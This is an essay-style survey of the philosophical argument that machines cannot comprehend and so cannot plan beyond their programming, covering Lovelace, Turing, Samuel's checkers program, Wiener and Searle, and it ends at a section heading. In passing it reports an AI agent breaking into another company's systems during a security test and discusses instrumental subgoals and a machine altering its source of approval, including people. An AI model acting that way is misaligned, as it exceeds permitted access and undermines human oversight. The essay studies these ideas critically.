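# The argument that machines cannot comprehend and so cannot plan beyond their programming

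## What the argument says and the terms it depends on

In the philosophy of artificial intelligence, some hold that machines cannot comprehend and so cannot plan beyond their programming. They argue that a computer can store and process any amount of information without understanding what it is about, and that a machine that understands nothing can only carry out what its makers put into it. The idea is older than the electronic computer. Ada Lovelace wrote in 1843 that the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer designed by Charles Babbage, had no pretensions to originate anything. The programmer Mark Halpern, in his essay *No Ghost in the Machine* (around 2020), treats her remark as settling what computers can be.

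Both halves of the argument turn up in the press of 2026. The Associated Press warned journalists that AI systems "do not think, feel, want, or understand", a sentence that Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Can’t Really ‘Go Rogue’* (2026) quotes with approval. And after OpenAI disclosed that one of its AI agents had got into the internal systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security test, The National's *No, AI does not have 'free will'* (2026) called the break-in an example of "systems behaving exactly as they were designed to – by us". The first statement is about comprehension and the second about programming. The full argument joins them:

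1. Planning beyond one's programming requires human-level comprehension.
2. Machines accumulate and process information but do not comprehend it.
3. Therefore machines cannot plan beyond their programming.

The argument has a valid form. If everything that plans beyond its programming comprehends, and no machine comprehends, then no machine plans beyond its programming. But the conclusion follows only if "comprehension" means the same thing in both premises, and "programming" means the same thing in the first premise and the conclusion. Similarly, if driving a truck requires a licence and Anna has no licence, then Anna may not drive a truck. But if "licence" means a fishing licence in the second premise, both premises can be true while Anna drives a truck legally.

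People who use the argument often don't distinguish between its terms. According to Mind Matters (2023), a website about natural and artificial intelligence, IBM's computer Watson doesn't understand the questions or the answers, follows a preprogrammed algorithm, and isn't conscious. Someone could accept any one of these claims and reject the other two.

### What people write and what training produces

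People write the rules that a conventional program follows. A programmer who wants a computer to sort parcels writes a rule such as "if the parcel has a London address, send it to dock 4", and the computer applies it. When a parcel ends up at the wrong dock, someone can look for the faulty line and rewrite it.

A learned system gets its behaviour from numbers, called parameters, that a computer adjusts automatically using data. People write the network's layout, which fixes how the parameters combine to turn an input into an output. They also write a training objective, which measures how wrong an output is, and an update rule, which changes the parameters to reduce that error. They do not write the parameters' final values.

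A model with a single parameter illustrates this. Suppose someone wants to predict how many hours a slow truck needs for a trip. They write the formula *hours = w × distance*, with distance in hundreds of kilometres, and start *w* at an arbitrary 0.5. They choose the squared error, (prediction − true hours)², as the objective. The update rule subtracts one tenth of the slope of that error from *w*. The slope is 2 × (prediction − true hours) × distance.

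Now they feed in one example, a trip of distance 2 that took 4 hours. The model predicts 1 hour, which is 3 too few. The slope is 2 × (−3) × 2 = −12, so *w* rises by 1.2, to 1.7. On a second pass over the same trip, the model predicts 3.4 hours and *w* rises to 1.94. A third pass raises it to 1.988. *w* is approaching 2, although nobody set it to 2. If the trip had taken 6 hours, the same code would have moved *w* towards 3.

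Large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, come from the same procedure on an enormous scale. In *Understanding Large Language Models*, Keller and Eisenmann (2026) describe the main objective as predicting the next token (a word or a fragment of one) from the tokens before it. Training on this objective tunes billions of parameters, and Keller and Eisenmann point out that researchers fail to predict many of the resulting capabilities from the objective, the data and the layout. People step in again afterwards, for instance by rating the model's outputs, and a further round of training shifts the parameters towards the outputs they preferred. Even then, people are grading behaviour, and the update rule finds the parameters that produce more of what they preferred.

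AI agents, which take actions as well as answer questions, have another human-written part, which van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) call the harness in *Agentic Large Language Models*. The harness is ordinary code around the model that assembles its prompts, calls external tools and repeats a cycle of reasoning, acting and observing until the task is complete. A programmer writes this loop, but not the output the model produces on each pass through it.

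People chose the code and the data, which together settled that *w* would approach 2. The 2 is therefore a consequence of what people did, but that doesn't mean they wrote it or even foresaw it. Halpern describes a program that learns to recognise cats as its weights go up and down, and he grants that nobody knows which features it uses. He still expects the result to prove "just more software". It is software, but whether it is *programming* depends on how we define the word. The argument is substantive only if programming means the instructions that people wrote. In a learned system, this definition covers the training procedure, the layout and any harness, but not the resulting behaviour.

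### What a plan is

Computer scientists who work on automated planning define it without mentioning minds. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2026) defines planning as finding a sequence of actions that transforms an initial state into a goal state. Its example is a truck that must take a package from Paris to London.

A state is a list of facts. At the start the truck is in Paris, the package is in Paris, and a road links Paris and London. The goal is another fact, that the package is in London. Each available action has conditions and effects:

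- *Load* requires the truck and the package to be in the same city. Afterwards the package is in the truck.
- *Drive* requires a road from the truck's city to another. Afterwards the truck is in the other city.
- *Unload* requires the package to be in the truck. Afterwards the package is in the truck's city.

The sequence load, drive, unload is valid, but drive, load, unload fails at the second step because the truck is in London and the package is still in Paris. In general, starting from a state *s₀*, each of the actions *a₁, …, aₙ* must be possible in the state that the previous one produces, and the final state *sₙ* must satisfy the goal. A simple program can check this, and Corrêa and colleagues use one to verify every plan they count.

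A plan in the ordinary sense is more than a valid sequence of actions. Somebody who presses buttons at random and happens to deliver the package didn't plan the delivery. Neither did a driver who follows a schedule from head office, though the driver does have a plan. So this report defines a plan as a sequence of actions chosen *because* it is expected to lead from the present state to the goal. The expectation might be a dispatcher's thought, or a prediction that a program computes by working out what each action would change. The definition shouldn't settle whether the program's prediction is enough, because that question is a large part of what premise 1 is about.

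### Two readings of "comprehension"

To comprehend, or understand, a subject is to grasp how its parts relate to each other, rather than just to know facts about it. A child who can recite every station on a railway line, but doesn't know which towns would lose their trains if a bridge closed, knows facts about the line without comprehending it. Most people would agree with this, but they disagree about what that grasp consists of.

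On one reading, comprehension is conscious. To comprehend "the bridge is closed" is to have its meaning present to one's mind, so a machine with no inner life can't comprehend it. Premise 2 looks strong on this reading, but it is very hard to check, because a system's performance doesn't reveal whether the system is conscious.

The other reading is functional. It defines comprehension by what a system can do and how its inner workings are organised, and takes no position on consciousness. The policy institute Chatham House (2023) used something close to this reading when it attributed AI's persistent failures to an inability to understand concepts and how they relate to each other, and to adapt to new information. A better system could make that diagnosis out of date even if the problem of consciousness remained unsolved. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) offers a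 deliberately minimal functional account that does not use human understanding as its standard.

Functional comprehension requires more than a high test score, though. According to *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026), understanding a domain means having a mental model that grounds robust competence in it, and predictive success alone doesn't establish that someone has such a model. Keller and Eisenmann report a similar division between ability-based accounts, which require successful performance, and model-based accounts, which require adequate internal representations. A machine can meet the first standard and fail the second, so evidence about both its behaviour and its internals bears on premise 2.

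The argument also depends on what "human-level" means in premise 1. *Beyond World Models* (2025) argues that an internal model of how the world works still falls short of human-level understanding. If so, that supports premise 2 for a demanding kind of comprehension. But premise 1 must then be true of the same kind, and it is hard to see why getting a package to London would require everything that human understanding involves. The more demanding the standard a defender sets to exclude machines, the less plausible it is that planning requires meeting it.

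*The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) finds that debates over whether AI systems understand often depend less on evidence than on differing assumptions about what understanding requires. It also warns that clarifying the concept won't by itself show whether the systems understand.

### Three readings of "beyond the programming"

The weakest reading of "beyond their programming" is that the machine takes **steps nobody wrote**. Conventional programs have done this for a long time. To describe the truck problem to a planning program, people write the three actions, the starting facts and the goal, and the program works out the order of the actions. With thirty packages and a dozen cities, nobody has seen the answer before the program produces it. Scorpion Maidu, a conventional planner that won a track of the 2023 International Planning Competition, found valid plans for 234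 of 360 new tasks that Corrêa and colleagues generated for their study.

A stricter reading for learned systems requires the machine to produce **a plan absent from the training data**. A language model that has read ten thousand accounts of deliveries might repeat one of them, and its steps would then come from a person, though not from a programmer. Researchers usually guard against this by making new tasks, as Corrêa and colleagues did. But novelty is a matter of degree, because a task can have new details and a familiar pattern, and people tend not to settle how much novelty a defender may fairly demand until they see the results. "Novel plan" should mean a plan that nobody wrote into the system and that isn't in the training data.

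Planning beyond programming can also mean pursuing **a goal nobody gave**. A lecturer at Russia's ITMO University has this sense in mind in Радио 1's *Ученый объяснил, почему человечество не потеряет контроль над ИИ* (roughly, "a scientist explains why humanity will not lose control of AI"), where he describes AI as a tool that has no self-awareness and cannot set goals on its own. It is easy to confuse a new goal with an unexpected way of reaching a given one. The New Indian Express' *Rogue AI more about man than machine* gives the example of an AI that is instructed to cut the cost of a company's computers and comes up with the idea of shutting some of them down. People gave it that goal but failed to anticipate the means.

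Planning, however, creates goals of its own. Any planner that solves the problem of getting the package to London must also aim to get the truck there, though nobody asked for that. Keller and Eisenmann compare this to evolution, where simple objectives such as staying alive and reproducing give rise to others, such as defending territory and forming social bonds. They cite evidence that language models' underlying architecture can acquire such instrumental objectives too. If subgoals count, machines already pursue goals that nobody stated. Excluding subgoals leaves the much narrower claim that a machine never comes to pursue an end that serves no purpose people gave it.

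### What the readings do to the argument

| "Comprehension" | "Beyond the programming" | Effect on the argument |
|---|---|---|
| Conscious, and part of what "plan" means | Any reading | Trivial: what isn't conscious doesn't plan consciously |
| Either reading | Ruled out, because "programming" covers everything training produces | Trivial: no behaviour could ever count |
| Functional | Steps nobody wrote | Testable; conventional planners already refute the conclusion |
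| Functional | A plan absent from the training data | Testable with newly made tasks |
| Functional | A goal nobody gave | Testable, once it is clear whether subgoals count |
| Conscious in premise 2, functional in premise 1 | Any reading | Equivocates |
| Either reading | A goal nobody gave in premise 1, steps nobody wrote in the conclusion | Equivocates |

A defender could also keep the conscious reading in both premises without building it into the word "plan". Premise 1 is then a strong empirical claim that nothing without consciousness ever finds its way to a goal by steps that nobody wrote. Scorpion Maidu is a counterexample, unless it is conscious. The natural reply is that what Scorpion Maidu does isn't *real* planning. That reply puts the argument in the first row of the table, where it is safe from this counterexample but implies nothing about what machines will do.

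The equivocations are tempting because each premise is most convincing on a different reading of "comprehend". Machines plausibly lack conscious understanding, and good planning plausibly requires some working model of the situation. But conscious understanding and a working model are different things, so it doesn't follow from these two claims that machines cannot plan beyond their programming.

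### Why people dispute it

Much of the controversy comes from a further conclusion, that AI cannot be dangerous by itself. Halpern calls fears of robots "taking over" baseless, and Saba, in *How Did Scientists Succumb to Aunt Edna?*, argues that language models are harmless on their own because they cannot tell what is true and so cannot follow a plan through. Drawing this conclusion from the claim that machines cannot plan beyond their programming requires another premise, that only a machine that can do so could cause serious harm that nobody intended.

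People on the other side mostly reject that addition. Future of Life Institute's *AI FAQ* lists, among other worries, an AI that does what people tell it to rather than what they really want, as genies do in stories. In The Tribune's *Superintelligent AI may not be ‘evil’, but humans could become obstacles*, the AI architect Juan Diego Raimondi, who stresses that he is speculating, compares the danger to the one that road builders pose to ants, which they have nothing against but which are in the way. Neither worry requires a conscious machine or a goal that nobody gave it. An ordinary goal is enough if the system is good at finding steps its makers didn't foresee. So the most appealing reading of the argument, that machines don't set their own ends, gives little reassurance about these dangers.

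Halpern concedes part of this. He accepts that a robot may do something disastrous because its designer overlooked a critical factor, and that the action may horrify the programmer who inadvertently caused it. But he denies that the robot decided anything, and he worries that people will blame the machine when they should blame its programmers and users. The column in Columbia Journalism Review raises the same concern about AI companies. Even if both are right about who is responsible for the damage, that doesn't tell us how much damage to expect.

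Doubts about dangerous AI don't have to depend on whether machines can comprehend. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, the computer scientist Cal Newport thinks that nobody knows how to build a machine too capable for people to control, but he expects "cyber mayhem" from reckless experiments with existing agents. Live Science's *We're not about to awaken an evil digital god* bases its scepticism on the claim that today's best models still fail at long-term planning and at performing reliably outside their training data. Both shortcomings can be measured, whatever one thinks about machine consciousness.

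## The view that a machine can only do what it was instructed to do

One argument that machines cannot plan beyond their programming does not depend on comprehension. It holds that a machine follows instructions written by people, so whatever the machine achieves comes from people. Arthur Samuel, a computer scientist at IBM, stated this view bluntly in 1960, a year after he reported that his program could learn to play checkers better than he did. He saw no conflict between the view and this result, and his reasons show what the view gets right and how much it leaves open.

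### The machine Lovelace described

Babbage lectured on his Analytical Engine in Turin in 1840, and Menabrea, a military engineer, published an account of the lectures in 1842. Ada Lovelace translated the account from French and added notes, which she wrote in close collaboration with Babbage.

*Notes by the Translator* (Lovelace, 1843) describes a design, since Babbage never completed the Engine. Punched cards, like those that control the pattern in a Jacquard loom, would determine which operations the Engine carried out and in what order, while the numbers would be stored on separate columns. The Engine could do the four operations of arithmetic, repeat a group of cards, and switch to a different process when a specified condition arose. Lovelace calculated that, with repetition, three cards could replace 330 in one algebra problem.

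Lovelace made her remark that the Analytical Engine cannot originate anything in her last note, to guard against exaggerated ideas of the machine. She added that it can do "whatever we know how to order it to perform", and that it can follow a mathematical analysis but can't anticipate any mathematical truth.

Lovelace denied that this limited the Engine to answers people already had. Babbage's earlier design, the Difference Engine, needed starting values that a person had already computed. The Analytical Engine needed only the series of operations, even if nobody had worked through the formula before. She hoped it would settle quantities that people couldn't calculate reliably by hand, such as the coefficients describing irregularities in the moon's motion. Astronomers had published several sets of about 295 of these, and only 101 coefficients agreed exactly in sign and amount. She even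 thought the Engine might compose music, if someone could express the relations between notes in a form it could work on.

So by "originate" Lovelace meant that a person has to know which operations to order, and that the Engine only carries them out. She can't have meant "produce a result that nobody has". The memoir she translated, Menabrea and Lovelace's *Sketch of The Analytical Engine Invented by Charles Babbage*, begins with the same division. It splits mathematical work into a mechanical part, which follows invariable laws, and a part that needs reasoning and belongs to the understanding. Halpern holds that the computer's value lies in its inability to think, because it "preserves our thoughts in executable form".

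This position is strong for conventional programs. Each step the machine takes follows an instruction that a person wrote, so if the step is a mistake, the person made it (Lovelace granted that the cards might give the Engine wrong orders). An unexpected result is like the remainder in a long division, which the numbers and the method determine even though the person doing the sum may not know it in advance. Nothing in this account seems to require a second source of ideas inside the machine.

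### Turing's replies

Turing (1950) took up Lovelace's remark twice in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the paper that introduced his imitation game. He started with the evidence she had, quoting Hartree's point that her statement doesn't rule out equipment that would "think for itself" or learn. The machines of her time didn't seem to have that property. Turing agreed, and added that the Analytical Engine was a universal computer. With enough storage and speed, and a suitable program, it could imitate any machine that moves step by step between definite states. If any such machine can originate something, in a sense the Engine could have too. Turing supposed that this argument hadn't occurred to Lovelace or Babbage.

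A defender can reverse the argument, though. If the Engine could never originate anything, and it could imitate every digital computer, then it seems no digital computer originates anything either. Universality is compatible with both arguments, but Lovelace's own wording favours Turing. She tied the Engine's powers to what "we know how to order it to perform", and in 1843 nobody knew how to order a machine to learn. On this reading, her remark is a sensible description of the state of the art and places no limit on later machines.

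Turing next replied to a version of Lovelace's objection, that a machine can never take us by surprise. He said machines surprised him all the time, mostly because he calculated in a hurry and got his expectations wrong. He expected critics to credit the surprise to a creative act of his own, not to the machine, but he replied that being surprised takes just as much of a creative act when the cause is a person or a book. He thought the objection rested on a fallacy to which philosophers and mathematicians are especially prone, that whoever knows a fact instantly knows everything that follows from it. Working out consequences would have no merit if that were true, but it is false, so a machine that works them out may be doing something valuable.

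Turing's point about consequences is a good one, but it doesn't answer Lovelace, who already expected the Engine to work out consequences that nobody knew. Surprise means only that an observer failed to predict what happened, which may be because it was original, because it was random, or because the observer was careless. Turing had put a small program on the Manchester computer that answered any sixteen-figure number with another, and he defied anyone to work out from its replies what it would do next. The program would surprise everyone who tried to predict it, but there is no reason to think that it planned anything.

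The legal scholar Delacroix, in *Computing machinery, surprises and originality* (2021), develops the objection with a more impressive case. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo made a move, known as move 37, whose value no expert had anticipated, and it forced them to rethink the game. Delacroix calls the move "generative" but not original, because it was one of the many moves the rules allow and its significance came from assumptions that human experts shared. The first reason would also rule out originality in human champions, whose moves are all allowed by the rules, and in poets, whose poems are all possible arrangements of letters. But she is right that the experts' astonishment can't make the move original. If it was original, that must be because of how AlphaGo arrived at it.

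Turing answered this view by describing machines that learn. Abramson (2008), in *Turing’s Responses to Two Objections*, argues that learning machines matter to Turing chiefly as an answer to Lovelace. Turing estimated that sixty people would need fifty years to write a program that imitates an adult mind, so he proposed writing a much simpler "child machine" and teaching it. In the simplest version, a punishment signal makes what the machine has just done less likely to recur, and a reward signal makes it more likely. He expected that the teacher would often have very little idea of what was going on inside the machine. Someone programming a calculation normally wants a clear picture of the machine's state at every moment, but a teacher gives that up. Turing thought that the claim that a machine can do only what we know how to order it to do "appears strange in face of this".

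He also addressed how learning can change a machine's rules if fixed rules govern everything it does. He answered that the rules describing how the machine responds to experience stay the same throughout, while learning changes only less pretentious rules that hold temporarily. He compared this with the Constitution of the United States, presumably because it stays in place while the laws passed under it change.

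This reply is stronger than the one from surprise because it holds even for an observer who predicted everything the machine did. Two copies of any learning program can behave differently after different experience, just as the truck model would have learned a different *w* from a slower trip. The instructions that people wrote therefore can't fully explain what either copy does.

Turing's idea of a machine that could learn was still mostly unrealized in 1950. He had taught one "child machine" a few things, but he said his teaching method was too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a real success.

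### Wiener and the checkers program

By the end of the decade there was a better example, which Norbert Wiener used in an article in *Science* in May 1960. Wiener was a mathematician at MIT who had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960), he set out to reject the common assumption that nothing can come out of a machine that people haven't put into it. He thought this assumption made the public complacent, because people inferred from it that a machine must always remain open to human interference, and so they laughed at warnings about machines taking control.

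Wiener's main evidence came from IBM's checkers-playing machines. A simple game-playing machine gives fixed weights to factors such as the pieces it has won and how freely its pieces can move, and it chooses the play with the highest total. A learning machine also examines its past games and looks for weights that would have matched the wins better. He reported that after 10 to 20 hours, such machines could clearly beat the person who had programmed them. He credited them with originality in both their tactics and the weights behind their strategy.

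Samuel had written IBM's learning checkers program and had described it the year before in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959). The details show exactly what he put into the program.

The program chooses a move by looking ahead. It works out its possible moves, the replies to each and so on, normally at least three moves deep, and scores the positions at the end. It then works backwards, assuming that it will choose high scores on its own turns and that the opponent will choose low ones. Suppose that move A allows replies leading to positions worth +5 and −4, while the replies to move B lead to +1 and +2. The opponent would answer A with the reply leading to −4, so the program plays B, which guarantees at least +1.

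Each score is a weighted sum of features of the board. In a made-up example, the score is 4 × (lead in pieces) + *w* × (lead in available moves). In position P, the program is one piece ahead of its opponent but has three fewer moves available. In position Q, the pieces are level and the program has one more move. If *w* is 0.5, P scores 2.5 and Q scores 0.5, so the program steers towards P. If *w* is 2, P scores −2 and Q scores 2, so it steers towards Q. Changing one weight changes the plan, even though the code stays the same.

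Samuel tried two ways of making the program learn. In rote learning, it stored positions it had met, along with the scores it had calculated for them by looking ahead. If a later three-move search ended in a stored position whose score already reflected three moves of looking ahead, the program was in effect searching six moves ahead. In the other method, the program stored weights instead of positions. One copy of the program adjusted its weights after every move while playing against another copy whose weights stayed fixed for the whole game. If the adjusting copy won, the other copy adopted its weights and they played again. Samuel reported that good amateurs described the resulting program as "tricky but beatable".

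Samuel gave the program the rules, a "sense of direction" that made it press on towards a win, and a list of features that might have something to do with the game. The list was incomplete and partly redundant. He left most of the weights open and did not say whether each feature was good or bad. He also chose not to supply standard openings or other human knowledge of how to play well. He reported that a program given this start could learn to play better than the person who wrote it in 8 or 10 hours of machine play.

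A program can beat its author without going beyond what he wrote. Pocket calculators are better at arithmetic than the people who design them, and a fast enough search might beat a mediocre checkers player without any learning. Samuel's follow-up paper, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, conceded that even a greatly improved version of his program couldn't outplay the masters. More importantly, Samuel didn't know the right weights. The program arrived at them through play, and they determined which positions it steered towards.

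Samuel did fix one sign in the program's scoring, so that having more pieces than the opponent always counted as good. If he had reversed it, the program would have played "give-away" checkers, in which the aim is to lose one's pieces, and learning would only have made it better at losing them. Samuel called this sign one of the instructions that define the machine's task.

### Samuel's answer

Samuel replied to Wiener in *Science* in September 1960, and Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* quotes the core of the reply. Samuel wrote that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that, apart from the occasional malfunction, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". In his view, the intentions a machine seems to have are the programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions" that it derives from the programmer's using the programmer's rules.

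The word "subsidiary" reconciles this with the checkers program. Samuel wanted the program to win, and he told it that pieces are worth having. Its preference for a particular kind of position is a subsidiary aim, which it derived from these by a procedure he had written. He could admit that he didn't know the weights and that the program beat him, and still maintain that it was pursuing his purpose by his method.

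Samuel and Wiener disagreed less about machines than their tone suggests. Wiener accepted that people may always be able to understand a machine's behaviour eventually, but he worried that they might understand it too late. Being able to brake doesn't help a driver who learns of the danger only after the car has hit the wall. Wiener imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output. The factory follows its owner's instructions, just as Samuel would say, but it bankrupts him with unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

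However, Wiener overreached when he concluded from the checkers results that such machines escape their makers' full control. Even when the program won, Samuel could have switched the computer off, and the program could make only checkers moves. The example shows only that a program can find a strategy its programmer didn't foresee and couldn't have written down.

Samuel never changed his mind. Samuel (1981) accused those who followed Wiener of "flaying the computer for man's failings" and called Wiener's fears an almost paranoid obsession. He preferred Wiener's claim from the early 1950s that machines are dangerous because they embody our own stupidity, not because they have a will of their own. He granted that computers had become much more complex since then, but thought the conclusion still held.

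### Magic or an illusion

Samuel concluded that a machine will do nothing until someone has instructed it how to proceed. He wrote that anyone who believes otherwise must believe either that magic exists or that the human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

If "how to proceed" means how to learn, the checkers program fits the premise, and neither Turing nor Wiener would object. If it means how to play, the program is a counterexample, because Samuel never told it which weights to use. The weights came from a procedure he wrote and the games the program played. So someone who doesn't believe in magic can accept that the machine has no source of ideas outside physics and still hold that it does things nobody told it how to do.

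The other horn of the dilemma assumes that a real will can't be mechanical. Many philosophers, called compatibilists, deny this. They think people act of their own will when they act on their own reasons and desires, even if physical causes in the brain fully explain those reasons and desires. Samuel gave no argument against them in the passage. Even if he was right that the human will isn't mechanical, it would follow only that machines have no will in that sense, not that they can't plan. His own program compared sequences of moves and chose one based on where it was expected to lead. If that counts as planning, planning doesn't require a will. If it doesn't, the reason can't be that the program followed instructions, because it chose the sequence by following them.

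### What "derived" gives away

By allowing derived intentions, Samuel gives up the claim that a machine cannot take steps that nobody wrote. He also has no principled way to deny that it can make plans that were absent from its training data, because the program can derive those too. Of the three readings of "beyond the programming", he keeps only the one about goals, claiming that a machine never pursues a goal that doesn't trace back to one that people gave it.

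The machine derives its subsidiary intentions from what the programmer wrote, which may not be what the programmer wanted. If Samuel had accidentally reversed the sign of the score for pieces, his program would have learned to lose expertly, though he wanted it to win. Its subsidiary intentions would all have followed from his instructions by his rules, yet they would have worked against him. In such a case it's misleading to say that the machine's intentions are really the programmer's. Wiener warned that we "had better be quite sure" that the purpose we put into a machine is the one we really desire.

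A defender might object that none of this is new. When the program plays against itself, all its experience comes from its code and the rules of checkers, so the final weights were implicit in the code from the start. That may well be true, but the theorems of geometry are implicit in Euclid's axioms in the same sense, and we still credit the people who prove them. The defence also works only for self-play. Samuel's program could also play people, so even if "nothing comes out which has not been put in", some of what was put in then came from opponents who had no hand in writing the program.

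### Genes, schooling and programmers

If deriving one's aims from someone else's instructions rules out originality, then human originality is in doubt too. Turing asked who can be sure that their original work isn't just the growth of a seed planted in them by teaching. He also compared building a learning machine to evolution. The structure of the child machine corresponds to hereditary material, changes to that structure to mutations, and the experimenter's judgement to natural selection.

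Samuel's reasoning can also be applied to a chess prodigy. Her genes gave her a brain that learns in certain ways and finds winning pleasant. Her parents and teachers supplied the rules, the openings and the encouragement. The plan she finds at the board derives from all of this, by processes she didn't choose. If she can still go beyond what she was given, then the fact that a machine's plans derive from what it was given doesn't by itself stop the machine from doing so too. If she can't, then nobody has ever planned beyond their programming, and it makes little sense to say that doing so takes human-level comprehension.

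One defence, Samuel's own, would be that the human will isn't mechanical, so a person adds something that no chain of causes supplied. This would block the comparison, but it's a large metaphysical claim, and the defence gives no reason to accept it.

A second answer is that neither genes nor evolution intend anything, so the prodigy's intentions can only be her own, whereas a programmer does have a purpose, so the machine's aims belong to the programmer. This has some force, but less for schooling, since parents and teachers have many intentions for a child. It also bears mainly on whom to praise or blame. Whether a machine can find a plan that nobody wrote doesn't depend on whether the person who wrote its learning rule had a purpose.

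The best answer comes from Delacroix's distinction between operational and creative autonomy. A pupil who has mastered long division has operational autonomy, because she can do new divisions without help. Creative autonomy is the ability to interpret inherited expectations and make something of one's own out of them. The prodigy can decide that winning matters less to her than beautiful play, or give up chess for medicine. Learning could change the weights in Samuel's program, but never the sign that made pieces worth having. Delacroix thinks that originality takes creative autonomy, and that no learning machine, Turing's or today's, has come anywhere near it.

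The defender is plainly right about the checkers program, but in giving this answer she abandons her original principle that a machine can't go beyond its instructions because it runs on instructions. The prodigy's ability to reconsider her aims also came from her genes and her upbringing, so what sets her apart can't be that her abilities came from nowhere. She differs from the program because she has an ability that it lacks. The defender is now claiming that machines lack the capacity to interpret what they have been given, and to support that claim she needs to explain what interpreting involves and why a machine couldn't do it.

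## The view that planning requires comprehension, which machines lack

The philosopher John Searle gave the most famous account of what machines lack. He argued in 1980 that a program works on the shapes of symbols, not their meanings, so running one isn't enough for understanding. In 2014 he concluded that computers have no motives and so can't turn against us. His original argument doesn't support that conclusion, and other writers have tried to supply the missing support by specifying what a machine without comprehension couldn't do.

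### The Chinese Room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) criticized a program by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned, and he storms out without paying. The story doesn't say whether he ate the hamburger, but the program can answer that he didn't because it contains a representation of what people know about restaurants. According to the view Searle called "strong AI", a computer with the right program literally understands such a story.

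Searle imagines himself locked in a room. He knows no Chinese, and the characters look to him like meaningless squiggles. People outside give him a batch of Chinese writing, then a second batch with rules in English for matching it to the first, then a third with rules that tell him which characters to hand back in response to which shapes. They call the three batches a script, a story and questions. They call what he hands back answers, and the English rules the program. Eventually the programmers write such good rules, and Searle follows them so well, that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's.

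The argument then takes three steps:

1. Searle does everything that a computer running the program would do.
2. He doesn't understand a word of the story.
3. Therefore running the program isn't enough for understanding the story.

Searle says it makes no difference which program he follows, so the argument should apply to language models too. The rule book would then contain billions of parameters, and he would follow it by multiplying and adding.

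Many people respond that Searle is only one part of the room. He has a ledger of rules, scratch paper and stacks of Chinese symbols, and perhaps the whole system understands Chinese even though he doesn't. Searle calls this the systems reply. He answers that he could memorise the rules and the symbols, do the calculations in his head and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. He adds that the reply begs the question, because the only reason to think the system understands is that it gives the right answers, and whether right answers are enough is what's in dispute.

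Searle's memorisation answer assumes that if the man doesn't understand Chinese, nothing running inside him can. This isn't safe to infer, because what is true of a host needn't be true of a system it runs. When one computer imitates another, for example, the imitated machine can crash while its host keeps running. This objection blocks Searle's argument but gives no reason to think that the system understands, and he is right that the systems reply doesn't give one either.

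The outcome of this exchange hardly matters for planning, though. Suppose the people outside describe the truck, the package and the road from Paris to London in Chinese, and ask for a plan. By hypothesis, Searle hands back the plan a competent Chinese speaker would give, which is to load, drive and unload. He doesn't know he is arranging a delivery, but anyone who follows the steps will deliver the package. The Chinese Room can't show that a machine without understanding gives worse plans than a person, because it assumes that the machine's answers are just as good. Someone who finds it convincing has a reason to doubt that planning requires comprehension, at least if comprehension is conscious. They could still insist that nobody could ever write such a program, but that is a different argument from Searle's.

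Searle thought that a machine could obviously think, since "we are precisely such machines", and that whether something with a different chemistry could too was an empirical question. He denied only that something could understand purely because it runs the right program.

### From no consciousness to no danger

In 2014 Searle reviewed Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a book about the risks of machines much more intelligent than people, and a book by the philosopher Luciano Floridi. The review, *What Your Computer Can't Know*, rests on a claim about calculators, which the blog post *Searle almost blows it on computational intelligence* (2017) quotes at length. Searle says that a person adding 2 and 2 is really computing, whatever anyone else thinks, while a pocket calculator only undergoes electrical changes, which count as a computation because conscious people interpret them that way.

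Searle infers that a computer has no psychology of its own. *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"* (Hibbard, 2014) quotes him as saying that superintelligent computers would have "no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency". He concludes that computers rising up by themselves are not a real danger, because something without motivation can't set out to kill us.

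Peter Levine's *John Searle explains why computers will not become our overlords* sympathetically presents the argument that our best computers won't want anything, so they are no more likely to rise up than our tables and chairs, and won't object if we change their instructions to keep ourselves in charge. But a chess program doesn't object to losing its queen either, and it still moves the queen out of danger. A machine can act to prevent an outcome without minding it, whereas tables and chairs are harmless because they don't act at all.

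Searle anticipated part of this by granting that appropriate behaviour is enough for many purposes. If a computer can fly planes, drive cars and win at chess, he wrote, who cares whether it is conscious? He made an exception for a malicious superintelligence, because its malice would have to be real, which he thought impossible without consciousness.

It's hard to see why malice should be the exception. A chess program chooses moves for where they lead, and Searle had just accepted that it can win without being conscious. *John Searle and the Threat of Artificial Intelligence* (The Hedgehog Review, 2014) also quotes him as finding it easy to imagine robots that a conscious person has programmed to kill every recognisable human in sight. Such a robot would have to find and reach people, which it could do without consciousness. So it differs from the superintelligence Searle dismisses in who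 supplied its goal. This is Samuel's position, and little follows from it about how harmful a machine's derived purposes might be.

Hibbard replied that Searle "has this backwards", because the danger of AI comes from its behaviour. Google works hard to make its self-driving cars safe, though nobody thinks the cars are malicious. Hibbard expected much greater danger from computers that run the whole economy and keep everyone company. He gave the example of a machine that could, without malice, modify the source of approval for its actions, which might mean modifying people.

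Floridi responded in a letter to The New York Review of Books. He agreed that digital systems can't think or know, and described them as no cleverer than a toaster. But he said that they outperform us in ever more tasks, and that the pressing problem is what our surroundings enable them to achieve. So someone can fully accept that machines don't comprehend without finding it reassuring.

Searle also argued that simulating something is different from duplicating it. A computer model of a heart doesn't pump blood. An artificial heart does, even though it has no muscle tissue, because it duplicates what matters about a real one. In the same way, he thought, a computer model of a brain only simulates consciousness. He may be right about consciousness, but some simulations are also the real thing. A computer that simulates someone doing a sum gets a real answer. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial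 General Intelligence Impossible?*, makes this point about information processing in general. Plans seem to be like sums in this respect, since a plan to load a package, drive it to London and unload it will get it there whether a person or a machine worked it out.

### The octopus under the sea

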